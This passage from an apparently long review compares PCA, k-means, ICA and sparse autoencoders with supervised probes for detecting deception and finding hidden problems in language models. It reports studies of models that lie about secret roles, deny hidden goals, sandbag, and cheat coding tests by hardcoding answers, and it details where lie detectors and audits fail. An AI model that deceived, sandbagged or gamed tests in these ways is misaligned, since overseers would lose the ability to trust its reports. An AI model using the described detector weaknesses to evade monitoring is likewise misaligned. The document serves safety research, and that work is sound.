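3. Subtract the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each question.
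4. Fit PCA to the differences and split the questions at zero on the first component.

If truth shifts activations by Δ, subtracting the activations for "no" from those for "yes" gives roughly +Δ when the right answer is yes and −Δ when it is no. When both answers are equally common, these differences have a large variance along Δ. The first principal component often corresponded to something like truth, although PCA doesn't show which end means true.

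In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the same procedure finds whatever feature is most prominent. They asked language models about the sentiment of film reviews and added a sentence giving the opinion of an expert named Alice, which was randomly set to positive or negative. PCA and k-means with two clusters then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In each pair, one answer agrees with Alice and the other doesn't, so the subtraction keeps her opinion just as it keeps the truth. Ending the prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random also misled both methods, reducing their accuracy on sentiment to chance.

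A lie often involves more than one point of view. If a model plays a character who denies a crime, an unsupervised component might track the character's claims, the user's beliefs or what the model represents as true. PCA and k-means don't favour the last of these over the other two.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied a related distinction between coherent statements, which may still be false, and ones that can't be true, such as "this sentence is false". Lee gave Gemma 3 4B 85 prompts containing coherent, contradictory, paradoxical and underdetermined statements, and used PCA and SAE latents only to describe the activations. In layer 12, the first principal component explained 92.2% of the variance, but it tracked the length of the activation almost perfectly. When Lee scaled all activations to the same length, the figure fell to 26.1%. A linear probe in layer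 18 still separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, although the components formed no clean clusters.

One SAE latent fired on only three prompts, all of them paradoxes (9% of the paradoxes tested). Three prompts chosen at random would all be paradoxes about 5% of the time, so a few such matches are likely by chance among 16,384 latents. The study also had no group of plainly false statements, so it doesn't show whether the model represents falsehood and impossibility along different directions.

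### Principal components of deceptive answers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, applied PCA to deception detection. They used answers from role-play scenarios in which the model has a reason to lie, and kept the first 100 principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They then trained probes on different subsets of these components and tested them in new situations. In one, a simulated trader writes a report after using inside information. In another, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

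| What the probe reads | AUC, trading report | AUC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| A small set chosen with labels from the test situation | 0.929 | 0.832 |

To choose the 19 components, a language model read the role-play answers at both ends of each component, described how they differed, and rated how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It saw no examples from the test situations. One highly rated component separated answers that denied or deflected from answers that gave specific details. Nineteen components chosen by variance did much worse on both tests.

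This is the strongest evidence so far that a classical decomposition can help detect deception, because reading the components improved the detector. It also shows that an analyst who reads only the first few principal components may miss the useful ones. However, Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training dataset, and their probes still needed labelled lies. Comparing the 19 components with random sets of 19 components would show how much the descriptions contributed. A contrast between denial and detail could also fail badly when an honest answer is a denial.

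### Supervised deception probes

The best-known supervised probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as simple facts, each paired with an honest and a deceptive system prompt, as in the Pluto example. A logistic regression is trained on all but the last five tokens of each fact, so it can't learn from whether the finished statement is true. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging and concealed insider trading. But it sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

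Two follow-ups show how much the result depends on the test. Bajwa and Poesio repeated the design on Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all their probes scored above 0.95 on a dataset where, as in the training data, honest and deceptive answers have identical wording and only the system prompt differs. On role-play scenarios where the answers differ, their best probe scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on the 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, which is plausible but untested.

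Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained only 2.7%. With the original prompts, the probe scored 0.374 on a dataset of lies told under pressure, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score to 0.697.

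Across ten datasets, the average AUC was 0.689 with the original prompts, 0.721 with the best single alternative and 0.797 with the best prompt for each dataset. The last figure is too high because it comes from choosing among many probes by their test results. Still, the large differences between datasets suggest that a probe should match the kind of deception someone is worried about.

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions can be misleading about whether the probes will transfer. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, it explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary explained 98%. As with refusal, a component with low cosine similarity to the probe could therefore still detect the same lies.

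### Lies and honest denials in the same words

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) made the last comparison in the table of matched prompts. It used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open models wrote. In the hardest part of Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows.

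In the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions distinguished these lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.936. But checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials and few of the honest answers are. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

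| Direction | AUC on identical denials |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.779 |
| Deceptive minus honest role-play, three versions | 0.712 to 0.721 |
| Questions the model can answer minus questions nobody can | 0.793 |
| Random directions, upper edge of the central 95% | 0.733 |

Random directions score surprisingly high. If the two groups differed only by sampling noise, the upper edge of these scores would be about 0.58. The scores are probably higher because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so many directions pick up differences in topic. A deception latent with an AUC of 0.72 on this test would be no better than a high-scoring random direction.

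The direction with the highest score measures whether the model knows the answer. A reply that denies knowledge is a lie if the model does know the answer, so a detector might work even if the model has no direction for lying. The result held clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

A probe that is good at ranking lies above honest answers can still miss them when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. The probe with an AUC of 0.936 flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Al Zami and colleagues also set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. Each of the six detectors they tested this way caught fewer than half the lies on every model.

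Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more training data and larger probes. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, most of which contain lies or honest answers that can be checked from the text alone. They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish a model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it didn't have.

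The probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, and the probe caught 94% of its false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. The lowest AUC was 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at maths. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have represented the goal as its own before then.

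These numbers probably overstate performance on harder cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning and the honest denials that the monitor passed. They also tested a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two replies. It did as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908.

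### Latents labelled "deception"

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether SAE latents with deception labels activate when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player has a secret role and is likely to lose if it admits it. All 38 models lied about their role at least once. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

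They also steered more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept lying about its role whether they turned these latents up or down. Similar steering did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked. The study is preliminary, with only 2 to 30 games per model.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared all latents on prompts about insider trading. Average activity differed clearly between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. But the most distinctive latents had labels such as securities regulation and trade-execution code, so they may only show whether a response made the illegal trade, not whether it lied about it.

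DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that inaccurate labels may explain the silent latents. This is plausible, but the labels could also be accurate. The texts that most activate the "deception and betrayal" latent could be novels or news stories. Such a latent would track text about deception (the second row in the table of matched prompts), so we would not expect it to fire when a model outputs "I am a Liberal".

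The objection about labels doesn't apply when researchers use labelled lies instead of descriptions. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried probes on SAE latents, but logistic regression on the activations worked best. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes on latents with probes on activations in Gemma 2 27B, using an SAE with 131,072 latents. The table gives AUCs for probes trained on a separate set of lies and for probes trained on half of the test dataset. The latter read the model's state after a follow-up question about deception.

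| Lie | Separate lies, activations | Separate lies, SAE | Same dataset, activations | Same dataset, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model's own identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE preserved nearly all the information that a probe could use, but it didn't help probes transfer to new kinds of lies. The probes had access to every latent, so the study doesn't show whether any single latent tracks lying. Gemma 2 27B isn't one of the four models that wrote the benchmark's lies, so it was probably reading another model's answers and may not have held the beliefs that made them lies.

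The SAE's training data could be another cause. Moustafa and colleagues used an SAE trained on activations from a base model, which may rarely have included cases of the model itself lying. For harmful intent, Google DeepMind's team closed only about half the gap by fine-tuning SAEs on chat data. None of the deception studies here tried such fine-tuning, so we don't know whether training data explains their results.

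There may also be no single latent for deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction from the activations. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that still carried information about deception, depending on the model. Many of these may reflect style or topic, but a method that reports one deception component would miss most of them.

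The failed steering is weak evidence against SAEs in particular. Bajwa and Poesio added a difference-in-means direction for deception to an honest model, which changed whether the model judged a transcript to be deceptive but hardly changed how deceptive its own answers were. Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction derived from role-play, which lowered Llama's average score for disclosing a hidden fact from 0.48 to 0.20 over 27 scenarios. Two random directions had no such effect. Both experiments tried to cause deception, which may be easier than preventing it.

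Poor labels are therefore a good explanation for the silent latents, but none of these comparisons shows that better-chosen latents detect lies more reliably than a probe on the activations.

### No test of ICA or NMF

None of these studies fitted ICA, NMF or semi-NMF to activations from lies. The k-means results from Farquhar and colleagues concern questions that don't involve lying, such as the sentiment of a film review. It is therefore unknown whether SAEs miss a deception component that a method needing less compute would find, or whether all these methods fail for the same reason.

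PCA's results don't show whether ICA or semi-NMF would find deception. The useful components in Yoo and Skapars' study often had low variance, which would not by itself stop ICA from finding them. But ICA might just as easily return components for denials, hedging or the topic of the question, since these can be as non-Gaussian as lying. Semi-NMF might separate several kinds of lie, or only the vocabulary that goes with each. A high score on ordinary honest and deceptive answers would not distinguish these possibilities. A test on identically worded denials, some honest and some deceptive, with random directions for comparison, could at least rule out wording as the explanation.

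## Searching for safety problems nobody has labelled

Refusal, harmful intent and deception have names, so researchers can collect examples and train a probe to detect them. A model may also have problems that nobody has thought of. It might flatter one group of users, for example, or argue against a kind of law only when someone mentions a specific bill. Without labelled examples, probes and difference-in-means can't target such a problem directly.

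Classical factorizations don't need labels, but they may miss rare features because researchers usually fit them with far fewer components, and on far less text, than SAEs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents that OpenAI had trained on 136 billion tokens. The strongest argument for SAEs is that an SAE this large may already contain a latent for a problem nobody has named.

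Someone still has to find that latent. Reading 2.1 million descriptions at 30 seconds each would take 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work. At the same rate, reading both ends of all 4,096 principal components of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B would take 68 hours. A search through a large SAE therefore needs a filter that cuts the list to a readable length, and the filter may contribute as much to a discovery as the SAE.

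### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs as discovery tools on tasks where the concept is the output rather than the input. One example is finding out which properties of news headlines predict clicks. The procedure for such a task is as follows:

1. Train an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome.
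3. Have a language model describe those latents, and treat each description as a hypothesis.

In earlier work by some of the same researchers, this approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short word sequences. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. A similar procedure showed that annotators often preferred toxic responses in the human preference data that developers use to train chat models, a safety problem that nobody had to suspect in advance.

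Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable latent matters less in discovery than in detection. A monitor fails if its latent misses half the cases, but in discovery researchers only need the latent to give them an idea, which they can then test by labelling texts directly. This is a convincing reason not to rule out SAEs for discovery because of their poor detection results.

The argument is less helpful for choosing between SAEs and classical methods. PCA, k-means, ICA and NMF also output concepts that nobody specified, and Peng and colleagues don't compare SAEs with PCA or k-means. The headline procedure also needs a known outcome, since step 2 uses the number of clicks. For a problem that nobody has noticed, there may be no outcome to predict, so the concepts would have to be filtered another way.

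### The hidden-objective auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem in a model without knowing what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then audited the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

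The game is good evidence that SAEs can help find an unknown problem, but it doesn't show that the teams needed them. The successful teams also probed the model's behaviour and searched its training data. The team that failed could only query the model, so it had no SAE, weights or training data. Because there were only four teams and the successful ones used several tools, the result can't show how much the SAE contributed.

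### Persona latents

Wang and colleagues used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. They looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing:

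1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each latent's score.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving the text coherent.
4. Read the texts on which those ten latents are most active.

The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, on jailbreaks that give the model a persona. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm. They argue that the model learns many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. The SAE therefore revealed something about the cause that would be hard to guess from the car advice alone. The behaviour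 itself was already known, and steps 1 and 3 both relied on a test for it.

Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data, to see how much the search depended on that test. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor could review that many latents in an afternoon. However, two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000, and the ranks are averages over nine fine-tuned models, while an auditor may have only one. The auditor would also have to recognise which latents mattered without a misalignment test to measure the effects of steering them.

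Once found, the latent may give early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment became visible only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but behaved more deceptively on others. By this stage, though, the toxic persona is a known concept, so difference-in-means is again a natural alternative.

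### A shared direction without an SAE

According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment with difference-in-means, comparing a misaligned model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. A single direction could therefore control much of the behaviour without any dictionary.

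Model diffing with an SAE is closely related to this. If the same SAE reads both models, and latent i has decoder vector dᵢ and score zᵢ, the change in the average reconstruction is

Σᵢ (average zᵢ after − average zᵢ before) dᵢ

The ranked list of latents therefore breaks down the difference in means between the two models, except for the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Individual latents can be informative. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors. Soligo and colleagues also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment, but they had to name each kind first.

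Any decomposition can break the difference down by component in this way. For PCA or ICA, the change in a component's average score is the dot product of its readout vector with the difference in means. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. This is useful testimony because they tried both, but it isn't a timed comparison with PCA or ICA.

A classical factorization can represent these personas if someone knows what to contrast. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen 2.5 14B read the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Singular value decomposition of the activation differences gave four directions for each of four subjects, and the subjects shared much of the same subspace. When Nadaf removed this shared subspace during fine-tuning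 on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Removing the shared subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

The study covers one model, and its contrast between reckless and cautious speakers starts from the assumption that personas matter. Wang and colleagues had pointed to personas a year earlier. This suggests it is reasonable to use an SAE to find an idea, then test and apply it with methods that need less compute.

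### Most of the latents that change are irrelevant

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the SAE comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would mostly cancel out. Even so, most of the 200 latents that rose or fell the most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation.

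The researchers read the descriptions and picked about 30 latents per model to steer. About a fifth of these caused misalignment. One latent in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil", made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning itself made at most 35% misaligned. How much a latent changed did not predict its effect, so an analyst can't just pick the latents that changed most.

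Vetter and colleagues also steered random latents from the same top 200. At the best strength that kept the text coherent, these made an average of 0.06 to 0.20% of answers misaligned in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the latents chosen using their descriptions. This large difference is the best evidence here that readable latents save an analyst work. But the researchers knew from earlier studies to favour descriptions that mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Someone without that knowledge might have passed over sarcasm as harmless.

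### Audits in 2026

Anthropic now uses SAEs when it assesses new models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried in the alignment assessment. Anthropic also tried attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, and activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words.

Anthropic followed this in April with a card for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Anthropic used gradients to find the latents that most influenced an output. Labels for these latents included "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". As with the deception latents in the previous section, such a label is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove what the model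 is doing.

Researchers need many models with known problems to measure how much a tool helps an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to disclose it. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each tool and ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

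The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. The success rate was 58.0% with the tool that had the audited model continue raw text, 53.2% with one that had it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that supplied the opening words of its answer.

An SAE clearly helped in auditing one model, which was biased against regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI governance. It did better still with activation oracles (14 audits) and with two of the prompt-writing tools (15 each). Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to illustrate what SAEs can do, so it isn't typical.

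Sometimes the SAE found relevant latents but the investigator failed to use them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have done more with the same latents.

The benchmark may also have used SAEs unhelpfully. The tool listed the most active latents on 50 general prompts, after filtering out incoherent ones. It didn't compare them with the latents active before the hidden behaviour was added, so most were probably active in the original model too. Model diffing, which makes this comparison, would remove many of them. It may not need an SAE either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared raw activations before and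 after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods based on prompting.

The design of a tool can matter a lot. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool in AuditBench, with a success rate of 22.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later used new contrasting examples and a different steering method. On the models trained on synthetic documents, the success rate was 83 to 91%, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. SAEs might improve with similar effort.

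This result also weakens the claim that supervised methods are useless for unknown problems. Honesty is a named concept with labelled examples, yet steering towards it exposed behaviours that nobody had labelled. This steering probably works best when the model is concealing something, and it may not help with a flaw that the model doesn't represent as a secret.

### Themes in three years of r/ChatGPT

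The most direct comparison of SAEs with classical methods for discovery uses Reddit posts. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts from a forum for ChatGPT users and trained an SAE with 128 latents on the posts' text embeddings. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In a simulation of live monitoring, the method raised an alert about therapy in October 2024, although the researchers used hindsight to choose which latents to monitor.

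They then repeated the analysis with 128 k-means clusters and with 64 principal components, treating each end of a component as a separate feature. They counted two features as similar if their scores across the posts had a higher cosine similarity than shuffled scores would. If one feature was similar to several from the other method, they counted this as a split or merge.

| | SAE and k-means | SAE and PCA |
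|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matches | 83 | 76 |
| SAE latents in splits or merges | 39 | 42 |
| Classical features in splits or merges | 35 | 44 |
| SAE latents with no counterpart | 6 | 10 |
| Classical features with no counterpart | 10 | 8 |

About 95% of the 128 SAE latents had a counterpart in k-means and 92% had one in PCA, counting splits and merges as well as one-to-one matches. The therapy theme appeared in all three methods. Dai and colleagues attribute the few unmatched features to the randomness of unsupervised methods, which is plausible given how much SAEs differ between random seeds.

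However, a match can be loose, because it only has to beat shuffled data. The k-means figures also deserve less weight than the PCA ones because, as the study defines them, k-means scores are never positive and SAE scores are never negative. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, even the best match between the two has a cosine of zero or less.

The study is strong evidence that finding broad themes in a collection of texts doesn't require an SAE. It is weaker evidence about rare safety features inside a chat model, because the embeddings summarise whole posts and come from a separate model, not from ChatGPT's activations. The SAE was also tiny, with four of its 128 latents active on each post, so an average latent was active on about 3% of posts. SAEs are supposed to have an advantage with features thousands of times rarer than that.

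The monitoring experiment is also a practical reason to prefer methods that are quick to refit. A dictionary fitted to the first 16 weeks of posts had a latent for using ChatGPT as a therapist, but the dictionary represented later posts too poorly to raise an alert. Dictionaries fitted to more recent posts did raise one.

### A fair test of added value

The best evidence for SAEs would be a rare safety problem that analysts find with an SAE but miss with a classical method after the same amount of work. None of the studies above reports such a case. AuditBench has no PCA, ICA or k-means tool, the r/ChatGPT study concerns common themes, and the persona studies began with a known behaviour.

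A suitable experiment would plant behaviours that occur on perhaps one request in 10,000 and give every analyst the same model, prompts and number of hours. One group would use an SAE, another would use PCA, ICA and k-means, and a third would only talk to the model. If the SAE group can compare the model with an earlier version, the classical group should be able to as well. The hours should include time spent on false leads, since a dictionary with a million latents can produce many more of them than the classical methods.

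The test needs about 58 independent audits per group to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 25% one at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. This is far more than a game with four human teams can provide. Automated investigators make that many audits feasible, but repeated audits of one model aren't independent, so the experiment would need many different behaviours.

After the audits, the researchers could use labels to check whether the classical dictionaries contained a good component for each behaviour that the analysts using them missed. If there was one, the analysts missed the behaviour because of how they searched or because the component was hard to interpret. If there wasn't, the SAE probably did better because of its larger dictionary or training set.

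### An order of work

Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to start with the methods that take the least work. The order below assumes the model has a public SAE.

| Step | What to do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour | Have another language model write many varied prompts, and read the answers for anything odd | New batches of prompts stop producing new kinds of oddity |
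| 2. Difference in means | Compare the model with an earlier version on the same prompts, then steer with the difference | Steering changes only the topic or style, or mixes several behaviours together |
| 3. PCA and k-means | Read both ends of the leading components, and the typical texts in each cluster | The components mostly track length, position or topic |
| 4. ICA or semi-NMF | Fit twice, and read the components that appear both times | The stable components respond only to single words or familiar themes |
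| 5. Public SAE | Rank latents by their change from the earlier version, read the top 200, and steer with the suspicious ones and some random ones | The suspicious latents steer no better than the random ones, or a planted problem doesn't show up |
| 6. New SAE | Train one on text closer to how people use the model | – |

An analyst who has no earlier version of the model can compare two sets of conversations, such as ones that users complained about and ones they didn't. An analyst who suspects that the model is hiding something can also try steering it towards honesty during step 1.

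Failing to find a problem is informative only if the method could have detected it. To check this, the analyst can add a known behaviour to the data, about as rare as the problems of interest (for example, one refusal in every 10,000 answers), and ask a colleague who doesn't know what it is to look for it. If the colleague misses it at step 3, an empty result from PCA is weak evidence that rare problems are absent, and the analyst should try the next method.

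A suspicious component found at any step is only a hypothesis. To test it, the analyst should write new prompts that ought to trigger the behaviour, along with similar ones that ought not to, and see how the model answers. If the behaviour is real, those answers are also the first labelled examples of it, and the analyst can switch to a probe or a difference-in-means direction built from them.
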